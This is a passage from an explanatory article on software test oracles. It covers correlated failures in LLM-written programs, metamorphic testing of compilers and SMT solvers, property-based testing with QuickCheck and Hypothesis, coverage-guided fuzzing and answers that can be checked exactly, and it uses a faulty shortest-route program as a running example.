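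Using more inputs or more programs helped only a little. For GPT-4o on the first benchmark, the detection rate rose from 68% to 74% with 10,000 inputs instead of 100, and from 72% to 81% with 50 programs instead of ten. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1, which makes the model choose unlikely words more often, had a larger effect, increasing the detection rate from 54% to 81%. Part of that gain may be illusory, because a higher temperature can also add one-off mistakes, which are the easiest kind to detect by comparison.

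### Different models, languages and prompts

A tester who wants programs to be more independent can vary the model, the programming language or the prompt. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents, varying the model and the language. It combined 23 models with three languages (Python, Rust and Pascal) and gave each combination the original specification. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests.

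On a million random inputs, 27 of these programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. The ratio of observed to expected joint failures is lower than in 1986, but one very poor program, with 10,469 failures, inflates the expected number. Among the Rust programs alone, there were 419 joint failures, whereas about five would be expected by chance.

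Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that can contain them.

Writing the programs in different languages did not prevent this mistake. Ron and colleagues could compare the failures of 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and in 81 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. This also happened in 55% of pairs from different agent systems and 65% of pairs from the same system.

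Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, mainly by removing failures that only one program made. The worst group of three failed on 419 inputs, far fewer than the worst single program, but the 95th percentile fell only from 429 to 419. Ron and colleagues call this strong evidence for N-version programming with agents. It is much weaker evidence for using agreement as a test oracle, because the majority was wrong on the failures that remained.

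A single specification may be unusual, so Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues used 224 programming-contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Twelve models wrote the programs, in five languages and from three styles of prompt. The researchers first discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. If two of the remaining programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, the expected number of shared failures is F₁F₂/T. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than this on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input.

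Nogueira and colleagues also compared the gain from voting with the gain it would bring if the programs failed independently. Voting among five programs achieved 24% of that gain when all came from the same model and 44% when they came from at least two. Mixing languages raised the share from 37% to 44%, and mixing prompts raised it only from 42% to 44%, even though one prompt asked for an unconventional solution. Using different models is therefore the most useful change, but even the best pair of models was less reliable than the best single model.

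Nogueira and colleagues' baseline treats all tests in a group as equally hard, so part of the excess in shared failures is Eckhardt and Lee's effect. Shared failures are the same problem for a tester whatever their cause. The choice of programming tasks matters more, because the researchers left out those that most programs failed badly, where shared errors could be even more common. Most of their models were also small or no longer recent.

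Adding more models does not necessarily prevent shared failures. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 63 hard contest problems to 18 models, and all 18 failed on five of them. That is about three times the number predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, though five is a small number to draw conclusions from. Chen explains the gap with a probability model in which all programs fail together with probability π, and otherwise each fails independently with probability α. The chance that all m programs fail is then π + (1 − π)αᵐ, which falls toward π as m grows.

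These code experiments record whether programs failed, but comparing outputs misses a failure only when the programs give the same wrong output. Studies of multiple-choice questions measure how often models give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) reports that when two models were both wrong on one set of questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87%, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A program can be wrong in far more ways than an answer chosen from a few options, so these percentages probably overstate the problem for code.

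It is unclear whether better models will share fewer failures. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where stronger models shared fewer failures with other models. Faulty answer keys could explain part of Kim and colleagues' result, because accurate models that all gave the right answer would be marked as sharing an error when the key was wrong.

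Old code in the training data may be one source of shared errors. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven older models on code with a history of bugs, and 44% of the bugs they wrote were identical to the historical ones. Models can also misread a task in the same way. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) describes a programming task that every model tested treated as the wrong kind of problem.

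## How can a program be tested by comparing its own outputs?

Metamorphic testing needs only one program. The tester runs it on an input, changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, runs it again, and checks whether the two outputs are related as predicted. For example, sin x = sin(180° − x) for every angle, so a tester can check that a program returns the same sine for 42° and 138° without knowing the correct value. If the program returns 0.669 for one and 0.671 for the other, it has a fault. If it returns 0.68 for both, the values are wrong but equal, so the test misses the error.

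*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method and its name. The first input is now usually called the source input and the changed one the follow-up input. The metamorphic relation that their outputs must satisfy can be an inequality rather than an equation. For instance, a search engine should not find more results when the user adds a word to the query. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) reports that Google returned about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing", which satisfies the relation.

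Programmers had already used equations like the one for sines to check numerical software, and Manuel Blum and others had used them to build self-testing programs with proven guarantees. Chen, Cheung and Yiu wanted a method that would work for any kind of program and make better use of tests that pass, which testers usually set aside. One of their examples is a faulty program for solving systems of linear equations. Given three equations, it returned the right solution, which can be confirmed by substitution. The order of the equations should make no difference, but when the second and third were swapped, the program reported no solution. Even a perfect oracle would have missed the fault on the first run, because the output was correct, but the metamorphic test found it because the follow-up input was also a new test.

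### Four relations for the route program

The faulty route program returns 6 for the journey from A to D, where the right answer is 5. Suppose the tester doesn't know the right answer. The roads run in both directions, so the distance from D to A should be the same. The program takes D–C–A and returns 6 again, so the test passes. A second test multiplies every road length by ten, which should multiply the answer by ten. The program returns 60, so this test passes too.

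The tester could also add two towns along the road from A to C, dividing it into pieces of length 1, 2 and 2. The pieces still add up to 5, so the shortest distance from A to D can't change. But the route along this road now consists of four roads, while A–B–C–D still has three, so the faulty program switches to A–B–C–D. It returns 5, after returning 6 for the original map. The two outputs should be equal, so the program has a fault, although the relation doesn't show which output is wrong.

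Reversing the journey and rescaling the lengths both leave the number of roads on each route unchanged, so the program chooses the same wrong route both times. A metamorphic relation can't expose a fault that affects both runs in the same way, just as comparing two programs can't expose a mistake they share. When the tester divides the road, the number of pieces also matters. With two pieces instead of three, both routes have three roads, and the result depends on how the program breaks ties.

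Chen, Cheung and Yiu also used a shortest-route program as an example, but theirs could overwrite a distance it had already found with a longer one. They suggested reversing the journey, or cutting the returned route at a town along the way and checking that the distances of the two parts add up to the total. Both relations expose this fault, but neither exposes the fewest-roads fault. For example, cutting the route A–C–D at C gives 5 + 1 = 6, which matches the returned total.

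Choosing a town that is not on the returned route works better. The shortest distance from A to D cannot exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to D. The faulty program returns 2 and 3 for these, which add up to less than the 6 it returns for A to D. So one relation can catch a fault that another, almost identical relation misses.

### Changing code that never runs

An obvious relation for compilers is that two source programs with the same behaviour should still behave the same after compilation. Such pairs are hard to generate automatically because it is difficult to prove that two programs do the same thing on every input. Le, Afshari and Su, in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, avoided this problem by requiring the programs to agree only on a given set of inputs I. They call programs P and Q equivalent modulo I if P(i) = Q(i) for every input i in I.

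Their tool, Orion, creates such pairs in three steps:

1. It compiles a program without optimisation, runs it on the chosen inputs, and records the outputs and which lines ran.
2. It randomly deletes some of the statements that did not run. The new program must behave the same on those inputs.
3. It compiles the new program at several optimisation levels, runs it on the same inputs and compares the outputs with the recorded ones.

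Deleting code that doesn't run on the test input can expose compiler bugs. A compiler has to produce correct code for every possible input, so the deletion can change how it analyses and optimises the rest of the program. The deletion also can't introduce undefined behaviour if the original program had none, which removes a major source of false alarms.

Orion once started from a small program in GCC's own test suite. The program passed values to a function that checked ten of them and aborted if any was wrong. All the values were right, so none of the ten abort commands ran, and Orion deleted five. This made the function short enough for Clang to copy its body into the place that called it. Two optimisations then conflicted. One loaded a three-byte structure with a single four-byte read. The other treated that read as undefined behaviour because it went past the end of the structure, so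 Clang left out instructions that should have filled in the values. The developer who fixed the bug called it "very, very concerning".

In eleven months, Le and colleagues filed 195 reports for GCC and LLVM. Developers confirmed 147 as distinct bugs and had fixed 110 by March 2014. The compiler produced wrong code in 95 of the 147, a high proportion for a method that also detects crashes. Some of the bugs affected ordinary software. For example, other people later found that one made GCC miscompile the video player MPlayer.

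Orion has only about 1,500 lines of code, but it depends heavily on the much larger Csmith. All but four of the 195 reports came from variants of Csmith's programs. Le and colleagues also found many inconsistencies using real open-source projects, but could reduce only one of these to an example small enough to report. Orion's deletions still mattered, because none of the original programs had triggered a bug before Orion changed them. Slides titled *emi testing* list two later tools, Athena and Hermes. Athena also inserts code into the parts that don't run, and Hermes changes code that does run.

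### Joining two formulas

Semantic Fusion applies a similar idea to SMT solvers, the programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, take two formulas with the same known answer and combine them into a new formula that must also have that answer. Take these two satisfiable formulas:

φ₁ = (x > 0) ∧ (x > 1)

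φ₂ = (y < 0) ∧ (y < 1)

Joining them with "and" would give a satisfiable formula, but a solver could handle each half separately. Semantic Fusion ties the halves together with a new variable z, which stands for x + y. Then x equals z − y, and y equals z − x, so the tool replaces some occurrences of x and y with these expressions:

φ = (x > 0) ∧ (z − y > 1) ∧ (z − x < 0) ∧ (y < 1)

φ is satisfiable because any solution of φ₁, such as x = 2, can be combined with any solution of φ₂, such as y = −1, by setting z = x + y = 1. Then z − y is 2 and z − x is −1, the original values of x and y, so every condition still holds. The same argument works for formulas of any size. If the solver returns "unsat" for φ, it has a bug.

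Replacing a variable can make an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable. For example, (x > 0) ∧ (x < 0) has no solution, but replacing the second x with z − y gives (x > 0) ∧ (z − y < 0), which is true for x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0. This happens because nothing requires z to equal x + y, so Winterer and colleagues add z = x + y as a further condition. They also join the two unsatisfiable formulas with "or" instead of "and", so the solver has to rule out both.

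Four months of testing Z3 and CVC4 produced 57 bug reports. Developers confirmed 45 of the bugs and fixed 41. Of the confirmed bugs, 29 were soundness bugs. These include more than two thirds of all soundness bugs found since 2015 in Z3's handling of nonlinear arithmetic, where variables can be multiplied together. In one case, Z3 gave a wrong answer for the fused formula but handled the two starting formulas correctly, both separately and when joined with "and" or "or".

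Semantic Fusion still needs starting formulas with known answers, and a mislabelled formula would cause a false alarm. Collections of such formulas already exist for SMT solvers, but few other kinds of software have anything similar. The *Fusion* page of the documentation for yinyang, the tool, recommends OpFuzz instead when several suitable solvers are available, so the developers evidently see Semantic Fusion as most useful when there is no other suitable solver for comparison.

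### Three ways to test a compiler

The bug counts for Csmith and Orion come from different years and compiler versions, so they can't show which method works better. *An Empirical Comparison of Compiler Testing Techniques* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2016) reports a controlled comparison of three methods. Each method tested GCC 4.4.3 and LLVM 2.6 for 90 hours per compiler, using programs from Csmith. The first compared GCC's results with LLVM's and used Intel's compiler to decide which was wrong. The second compared one compiler's results at different optimisation levels. The third was equivalence modulo inputs.

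They also needed a way to count bugs, because many failing programs can have the same cause. In a sample of five GCC bugs, one caused 877 programs to fail and three caused only one failure each. For every failing program, they searched the compiler's later history for the change that fixed the failure, then counted the distinct changes. This method works only on old compiler versions whose bugs have since been fixed.

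| Method | Compilations per test program | Bugs found in 90 hours per compiler | Bugs found on identical programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing optimisation levels | 5 | 31 | 28 |
| Comparing different compilers | 11 | 26 | 34 |
| Equivalence modulo inputs | 45 | 16 | 16 |

Speed had the largest effect on the results. Comparing optimisation levels covered more than 60,000 test programs for each compiler, while equivalence modulo inputs covered about 5,000 because it also had to compile eight variants of each. Speed wasn't the only factor, because when all three methods checked the same programs, including the variants, comparing different compilers found the most bugs and equivalence modulo inputs still found the fewest.

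Comparing optimisation levels is also a metamorphic test, since the level should not affect what the compiled program does. It found every GCC bug that comparing different compilers found. In LLVM, however, five bugs gave the same wrong result at every level, so only comparison with a second compiler exposed them.

Equivalence modulo inputs was still worth running, because it found five bugs that neither of the other methods found. The old compiler versions may also have put it at a disadvantage, since they probably still contained many bugs that Csmith's programs can trigger directly. Le and colleagues, by contrast, tested compilers whose developers had already fixed many of those bugs.

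### Finding enough relations

Specialists have spent years looking for good relations for compilers and solvers. To see what less experienced people can do, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, gave computing students three hours of training. The students then worked alone and had 90 minutes per program to write down relations for five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines, which did tasks such as multiplying matrices and packing items into knapsacks. Each student found between two and six relations per program on average, and together they found 99 different valid ones.

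Liu and colleagues then used mutation testing, which plants small artificial faults in a program to see how many the tests catch. They compared the relations with two kinds of random testing, one that detected only crashes and one that used the correct program as an oracle. If the crash-only tests caught 100 faults and the tests with the oracle caught 300, relations that caught 280 would close 90% of the gap.

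On average, three to six randomly chosen relations closed 90% of the gap, depending on the program. In 30 of 51 cases, the relations that a single student wrote for a program were enough. With all the relations, metamorphic testing caught at least 95% as many faults as the oracle on every program. On three programs it caught more than the oracle, because the follow-up inputs reached faults that the random inputs did not. The relations also exposed three real faults in two of the programs, which came from published code.

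Of the 99 relations, 19 closed at least 90% of the gap on their own, and 14 closed less than 10%. Sets of relations that experienced assessors judged dissimilar generally caught more faults than random sets of the same size.

This is encouraging, but the programs were short, their specifications were clear, and the students knew the subject. The planted faults were small slips, such as a wrong arithmetic operator, so the study gives little evidence about faults that come from misunderstanding the task. For example, a tester who thinks "shortest" means "fewest roads" would expect the answer to change when a road is divided, so they would reject the relation in the students' style that exposes the fault most clearly.

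Segura and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on metamorphic testing, which report about 295 real faults in 36 programs. They conclude that fewer than ten relations are usually enough. Their evidence is weaker than the student experiment's because it is based on how many relations researchers used, and few of those researchers measured what additional relations would have found.

For choosing relations, some researchers recommend studying the program's algorithm, while others found that relations close to the algorithm work poorly and recommend starting from the meaning of the task. There is more agreement that the follow-up input should make the program run as differently as possible from how it ran on the source input. This fits the route program, whose fault showed only when dividing a road made it take another route. A relation should also be hard to satisfy by luck. The search-engine relation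 is weak in this respect, because a very wrong count can still be smaller than 4.2 million.

Software can also search for relations by running a program many times and looking for equations that its inputs and outputs satisfy. But these equations describe what the program does, which may include its faults, so an expert has to confirm them. Relations from a language model need the same confirmation.

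### When the relation itself is wrong

A tester can easily write down a relation that sounds right but is false. Suppose a tester expects that adding 2 to the length of every road will add 2 to the answer for each road on the route. The correct route program first returns 5 for A to D, using the three roads of A–B–C–D, so the tester expects 11 after the change. But A–C–D is now the shortest route, with length 10, so the correct program returns 10 and fails the test. The faulty program's answer goes from 6 to 10 on its two-road route, so it passes.

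Other relations hold only under certain conditions. Reversing a journey is a valid test only if there are no one-way streets. Students in a study by Liu and colleagues proposed up to three invalid relations per program. Their trainers could usually spot an invalid one in less than a minute, but they knew the specifications very well.

The problem is worse when a relation is only approximately true. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes tests of three language models with 36 relations. One such relation is that rewording a text should not change the model's answer to a question about it. A single relation like this can check millions of inputs without labels. But rewording sometimes changes the meaning, and two different answers can both be acceptable. When Terragni's group examined 937 violations by hand, about 62% were real faults and the rest were false alarms.

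For some kinds of software, mathematical theory can supply relations that are certain to hold. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, apply such relations to AI systems that turn a written problem, such as how to meet customer demand at the lowest cost, into an optimisation model. A solver then finds the best plan for the model. If the AI omits or reverses a constraint, the solver will still return a plan, and nobody has the right answer to compare it with.

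Each number in the written problem has a role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost, and the role determines how the best plan can change when the number does. Raising a capacity can never make the best plan worse, because every plan that was possible before is still possible. If the only goal is to minimize cost and every requirement drops to zero, the cheapest plan must cost nothing. If two products play identical roles, swapping all their figures must not change the best value. Li and Hai prove that a model that uses every number in its stated role passes all such tests.

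Li and Hai compared their tests with an earlier method that shrinks a capacity to a thousandth of its value and reports a missing constraint if the best value moves by less than 5%. In a correct model, the best value may not move at all, because some other limit is tighter. The earlier method raised false alarms on 54.9% of 326 correct models, while their tests raised none. They also prove that changing the 5% threshold can't solve this. For any threshold above zero, there are correct models that the method will reject, and with a threshold of zero it never reports anything.

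Avoiding false alarms came at the price of many misses. Li and Hai planted 3,361 errors of five common types, such as a reversed constraint or a missing cost, and their tests caught 56.1%. They also prove that some errors are out of reach:

- If the model multiplies its whole objective, such as the total cost, by a positive number, no test of this kind will notice. This is harmless, because the best plan stays the same.
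- If the model contains an extra constraint that makes no difference at any of the tested settings, it gives the same results as a correct model. The constraint could still matter at a setting that nobody tested.
- If the model uses one figure in the wrong unit, so that a cost is always ten times too high, it passes every test that changes only that figure. The wrong cost still rises and falls as a cost should. Swapping the figures of two equivalent products can expose the error, because the factor of ten then applies to a different cost.

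The experiments matched these predictions. The tests caught none of the planted errors of the first two types. They caught 38.8% of the unit errors, and nearly all of those were caught by swapping figures.

These results came from problems for which people had already written the correct model. In normal use there is no such model, and a language model has to infer the role of each number from the text. Across all the planted errors, including the undetectable ones, detection fell from 44.5% to 29.2% without the correct model. The tests no longer caught any missing constraints, because catching those requires knowing which constraints should be there.

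False alarms also returned. The tests flagged 155 of the 562 AI-written models that gave the right final value. Li and Hai attribute about three quarters of these flags to mistakes in working out the roles, and most of the others to real defects in models that had reached the right value by accident. Skipping a test whenever the stated role conflicted with how the model used the number cut these flags from 155 to 13, but also cut the share of wrong models caught from 27.6% to 15.9%.

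## How do general properties and random inputs replace expected outputs?

Property-based testing checks a property, a condition that must hold for every valid input. A tool generates a hundred or more random inputs and runs the program on them, searching for one that breaks the property. The property can be a metamorphic relation or a comparison with a second program, so the method overlaps with metamorphic and differential testing. It adds an automatic search for failing inputs, which matters because a tester who draws maps by hand may never draw one on which the route program fails.

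If a road joins towns u and v, the distance from the start to v should be at most the distance to u plus the length of the road, because anyone who can reach u can continue along that road to v. A tester can check the route program against this property. On the four-road map, the faulty program returns 2 for A to B and 5 for A to C. The road B–C has length 2, so the distance to C can be at most 2 + 2 = 4, and the program's answer of 5 violates the property. The tester needs no expected output, because the 2 and the 5 both come from the program. But the property can miss distances that are too short. For example, a program that returned 0 for every pair of towns would satisfy it on any map.

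### QuickCheck and Hypothesis

Claessen and Hughes (2000) presented *QuickCheck*, a Haskell library of about 300 lines. The programmer writes each property as a function that returns true or false, and QuickCheck calls it with 100 sets of random arguments, starting with small ones. One example property is that reversing two joined lists gives the same result as reversing each list and joining them in the opposite order. If the programmer forgets to swap the order, QuickCheck soon finds a counterexample, such as the lists [2] and [−2, 1].

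In that case the property is wrong and the function that reverses lists is correct. A failed property, like a disagreement between two programs, doesn't show which side is wrong. When Claessen and Hughes tested a larger program, which looks for substitutions that make two symbolic expressions identical, they found no faults in the program but did find mistakes in its specification. The specification had perhaps taken more work to get right than the program.

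Most major programming languages now have a similar library. The most widely used is Hypothesis, for Python. *Property-based testing in Python* (de Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of more than 30,000 Python developers in which only 4% mentioned Hypothesis, compared with 53% for pytest, the leading tool for ordinary tests. The developers of Hypothesis have collected 28,928 tests from 1,529 code repositories. The average test runs about 30 lines of the user's code, so most check a small part of a program.

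De Oliveira and colleagues wrote an addition function that subtracts by mistake when its first number is greater than 10,000, and used Hypothesis to test the property that add(x, y) equals add(y, x). Hypothesis reported the counterexample x = 10001, y = 1. These are the simplest values that fail, because the function adds correctly when x = 10000, and adding and subtracting give the same result when y = 0. A programmer can guess from the value 10001 where to look for the mistake.

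### Shrinking a failing input

The first failing input that random search finds is often large and full of irrelevant detail, so the tool shrinks it by repeatedly trying smaller versions and keeping those that still fail. McKeeman shortened C programs in the same way. Andy Gill, an early user of QuickCheck, added shrinking to it while developing a library for formatting text.

For the route program, the first failing map might have a dozen towns and twenty roads. The tool removes towns and roads one at a time, restoring any whose removal makes the property hold, and then lowers the lengths. If lengths are positive whole numbers and no two roads join the same pair of towns, this can end with a triangle whose sides are 1, 1 and 3. The faulty program takes the direct road of length 3, although the other two roads add up to 2. Removing any of the three roads would leave no choice of route, and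 shortening the long road to 2 would make both routes equally short, so the property would hold in either case.

Some libraries leave part of this work to the user. For *Property-Based Testing in Practice*, Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues (2024) held 30 interviews with developers at the trading firm Jane Street, who mostly use a version of QuickCheck for the language OCaml. Several disliked writing the code that shrinks inputs, and one pointed out how easily this code can break a rule that valid inputs must follow. For example, if it deletes a town from a map but leaves the town's roads, a correct route program may fail on the result. Hypothesis avoids this by shrinking the sequence of random choices behind an input and running the generator again, so every smaller input is one the generator could have produced.

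Shrinking can also mislead. The developers of Hypothesis describe cases in which a tool starts shrinking an example of one bug and ends up with an example of a different one. They also warn that a shrunk example can make a bug look less serious than it is. In the triangle, the route program's answer is only 1 too long, which doesn't show how large the error can be on a real map.

### Common kinds of property

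Testers often start from a few familiar patterns:

- A round trip applies an operation and then its inverse. If a program saves a road map to a file and loads it again, the result must be the same map.
- An invariant is a fact that an operation must preserve. For example, sorting a list must not change its length.
- Idempotence means that repeating an operation has no further effect. Sorting a list a second time must leave it as it was.
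- Agreement with a simple model means that a complicated program must give the same results as a simpler one. Claessen and Hughes compared two methods of detecting contradictions in logical formulas and found three bugs, all of which came from unjustified assumptions about the input.
- For a system that remembers things between calls, the generator produces sequences of operations. Suppose a route service stores its answers to save time. A random sequence might ask for the distance from A to D, close the road B–C and ask again. The right answers are 5 and then 6, but a service that forgets to clear its stored answers returns 5 twice. A simple model that recalculates every answer would expose the fault.

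Even a simple round-trip test can find bugs. Increment's *In praise of property-based testing* describes a test for Argon2, a library that hashes passwords for safe storage. The test hashed a random password and checked that the library accepted the original. Argon2 was hard to test because it accepts many settings, and by varying them Hypothesis exposed a bug in the code that connects Argon2 to Python.

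Agreement with another implementation is the most popular kind of property. Developers described using it in 17 of the 30 Jane Street interviews, compared with 11 for round trips, and it accounts for about 30% of the 367 Python tests that de Oliveira and colleagues classified. So in practice, many property-based tests still depend on having a second program. Without one, the tester has to think of a property, and in 16 of the interviews developers said that writing specifications slowed them down. (AI agents have begun to write properties too.)

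A set of properties can also omit the most important requirement. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, describes an air traffic control simulator in which an aircraft was supposed to fly an oval holding pattern over a fixed point. It flew the right shape 8.5 nautical miles away from the point. The property-based tests passed throughout because they checked the order in which the aircraft flew the parts of the pattern, but not its position.

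### Why generators are the hard part

Many properties apply only to inputs that meet a precondition. Claessen and Hughes tested whether a function that inserts a number into a sorted list keeps the list sorted. The simplest way to generate inputs is to produce random lists and discard the unsorted ones. QuickCheck stops after 1,000 attempts by default, and in one run those attempts produced only 64 usable lists.

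The lists that remained were also a poor sample. In a run that reached 100 tests, 49 lists were empty, 32 had one number and only 19 were longer. A list with no numbers or one number is always sorted, but a random list of ten different numbers is sorted only about once in 3.6 million times. A faulty function that works only on very short lists could easily pass such a test. For the program that matches symbolic expressions, over 95% of the usable tests were especially easy because one of the expressions was a single variable. Claessen and Hughes wrote a generator that started from one expression and replaced parts of it with variables in two different ways, which cut the share of easy cases to 20–25%.

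Generating random inputs and discarding the invalid ones works less well as the precondition gets stricter. *Etna* (Keles, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of input. In a binary search tree, every value must be greater than all those to its left and smaller than all those to its right. Random trees satisfy this rule often enough that the method finds every bug in a standard set of exercises. It works less well for red-black trees, which must also follow rules about colour and balance. It is hopeless for C programs without undefined behaviour, so Csmith constructs valid programs directly.

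If the program checks its inputs, a naive generator may test little except the error handling. A route-finding program that reads its map from a file will reject nearly every file of random characters before it looks for a route. If the generator produces valid maps with too few roads, most pairs of towns will have no route between them, and the program will correctly return "no route" in most tests.

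The range of values also matters. Suppose a generator produces triangles of roads and chooses each length at random from 1 to 100. In about half of these triangles, one road is longer than the other two together, so testing from every town exposes the fewest-roads fault almost at once. If the generator chooses lengths from 50 to 100, perhaps because those seem more realistic, the tests never expose the fault, because any two roads add up to at least 100 and the direct road can't be longer than that.

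One participant at Jane Street called writing generators for valid data "the biggest annoyance" of using QuickCheck. De Oliveira and colleagues found that 37% of 213 questions about Hypothesis on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow were about generating data, the largest group. Libraries can derive a generator from the type of the data, and 19 of the Jane Street participants used this feature, but the type rarely captures all the rules the data must follow. Developers can get around this by making the type stricter. If a setting can only be 0, 1 or 2, a type with exactly three values gives a better generator than one that allows any whole number.

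### How well property-based tests find faults

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) compared property-based tests with unit tests, which check small parts of a program on chosen inputs. They used mutation testing, planting small faults in 40 Python projects that use Hypothesis and running the projects' own tests. On average, each property-based test caught about 50 times as many faults as each unit test.

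That figure compares single tests, and the projects had far more unit tests. Canedo reports that the study's tests caught 1,610 planted faults in total. Unit tests caught 1,365 of them and property-based tests caught 467. The property-based tests caught 245 faults that the unit tests missed, so they were a useful addition to the unit tests but not a replacement for them. A single property-based test also runs the program on many inputs, so we should expect it to catch more faults than a test with one input.

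Of the faults that property-based tests found, 76% appeared within the first 20 inputs, and 96% within 350. This supports the practice at Jane Street, where developers run these tests as they work and allow them between 50 milliseconds and 30 seconds. But the percentages exclude faults that no run found, which would include those that need a rare input.

Ravi and Coblenz also found that tests that looked for exceptions (the errors a program raises when something goes wrong), checked types or checked that a collection contained an item were over 19 times as effective as tests of other kinds of property. This may partly reflect the faults they planted, because a small random change to a program often makes it fail in an obvious way. But a misunderstanding, such as taking "shortest" to mean "fewest roads", produces an answer of the right type and raises no exception.

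Canedo's own results were less favourable. Twelve sets of property-based tests for the flight simulator caught only three of 366 planted faults that the hand-written tests had missed, although they were 6 to 33 times as efficient per test. Several of the properties took their expected values from the code under test. One required the width of the holding pattern to be within 6% of twice the aircraft's turning radius. A planted fault reduced the speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the pattern 24% too narrow. The test still passed because it calculated the turning radius with the same faulty code, so both numbers were wrong. When Canedo based the test on published flight procedures instead, it caught eight more of 46 planted faults. These results come from one system and one author, but the mistake would be easy to make elsewhere.

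In the Jane Street interviews, ten of the 30 participants said that property-based tests had found bugs that other methods had not. Most participants were experienced users who liked the method, and the researchers, who work on property-based testing, could find only two critics to interview. Even in this group, 11 admitted that they did not think hard enough about whether their tests were effective. Another remembered a bug in published code that the tests had missed because the generator never produced the case the participant had in mind.

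Recent tools can find more bugs than anyone has time to fix. In *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, Keles (2026) describes filing more than 500 bug reports in about a month on software that others had already tested well. The maintainers questioned only one. But Keles doubts that an old bug is always worth fixing if no user has encountered it, and concludes that testing is most valuable while developers are still writing the code.

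### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Property-based tests usually check small parts of a program for a few seconds. Fuzzers usually test whole programs for hours or days, and they need much less information about what a valid input looks like. Most of them use code coverage to guide the search. As GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* explains, the common fuzzers record "edges", each of which is a step from one block of instructions to another. The search goes like this:

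1. The fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, such as small image files.
2. It picks a sample and changes it at random, for instance by flipping a bit or deleting a piece.
3. It runs the program on the new input and records which edges the run used.
4. If the run used an edge that no earlier run had used, the fuzzer adds the input to its samples. Otherwise it discards the input.
5. If the program crashed, the fuzzer saves the input for a person to examine. It then goes back to step 2, often hundreds or thousands of times a second.

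Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with four particular bytes. A random file has one chance in about 4.3 billion of passing. But if the program compares the bytes one at a time, each correct byte makes execution follow a new edge, so a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps that file and builds on it. A random value for the next byte then has one chance in 256 of being right. Some property-based tools now use coverage in the same way to satisfy strict preconditions.

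Checking only for crashes would miss many memory errors, because a C program can read beyond the end of a table without any visible effect. If the route program stores the distances to ten towns and a faulty loop reads an eleventh, the program may use whatever number comes next in memory and carry on. A sanitizer is a set of checks that the compiler adds to a program to make such errors visible. The best-known one, AddressSanitizer, places forbidden zones around each piece of memory and stops the program with an error report as soon as the program reads or writes in one.

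OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google launched in 2016, runs fuzzers with sanitizers on open-source software. By May 2025, according to Google, it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects. The number of projects given on GitHub is now more than 1,300. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, report that the service's false positive rate is close to zero, whereas AI systems that look for bugs by reading code often raise false alarms. The low rate is plausible because a crash or an illegal memory access is a fault under almost any specification. The service now also uses an AI agent to write patches for memory errors in C and C++.

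These totals don't show how many faults remain. GitHub reports that one of its researchers found 29 new vulnerabilities in the media software GStreamer, which OSS-Fuzz had been testing for seven years. The fuzzers had reached only about 19% of its code. Higher coverage alone would not have exposed some other faults. In one example, a fuzzer ran a function 1,910 times without finding that it divides by zero when a certain field is exactly 4,312. Another fault, in the PDF library Poppler, took 12 hours to trigger, but fuzzers typically limit each run to a few milliseconds.

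A fuzzer would detect those faults if it reached them, but it could run the faulty route program on every possible map without reporting anything, because returning 6 instead of 5 breaks no memory rule and causes no crash. Fuzzing can also find wrong results, such as a mistake Google describes in how the security library OpenSSL carried digits in its arithmetic, but only if something checks the result. For the route program, the tester can add an assertion, an instruction that stops the program if a condition is false, and use the road property as the condition. The fuzzer will then report the wrong distance as a crash.

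## Which answers are cheaper to check than to compute?

A wrong answer can satisfy a metamorphic relation or a typical property. For some tasks, though, a tester can confirm that an answer is exactly right without being able to compute it. This works for the route program, for example, if it returns the distance from the start to every town, not just to the destination.

The road property already does most of the work. For every road between towns u and v, in both directions, it requires

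distance(v) ≤ distance(u) + length

This can miss distances that are too short, so the tester adds two conditions. The start must have distance 0, and every reported distance must be the length of a real route. If all three conditions hold, every distance is right:

- No distance is too long. Along a shortest route, the reported distance starts at 0 and grows by at most the length of each road, so it never exceeds the true distance.
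- No distance is too short, because no real route is shorter than the shortest one.

On the four-road map, the faulty program meets both added conditions and fails only the road property. If a program wrongly reports that a town has no route, the tester can treat the town's distance as infinite, and the road property will fail for some road on the way there.

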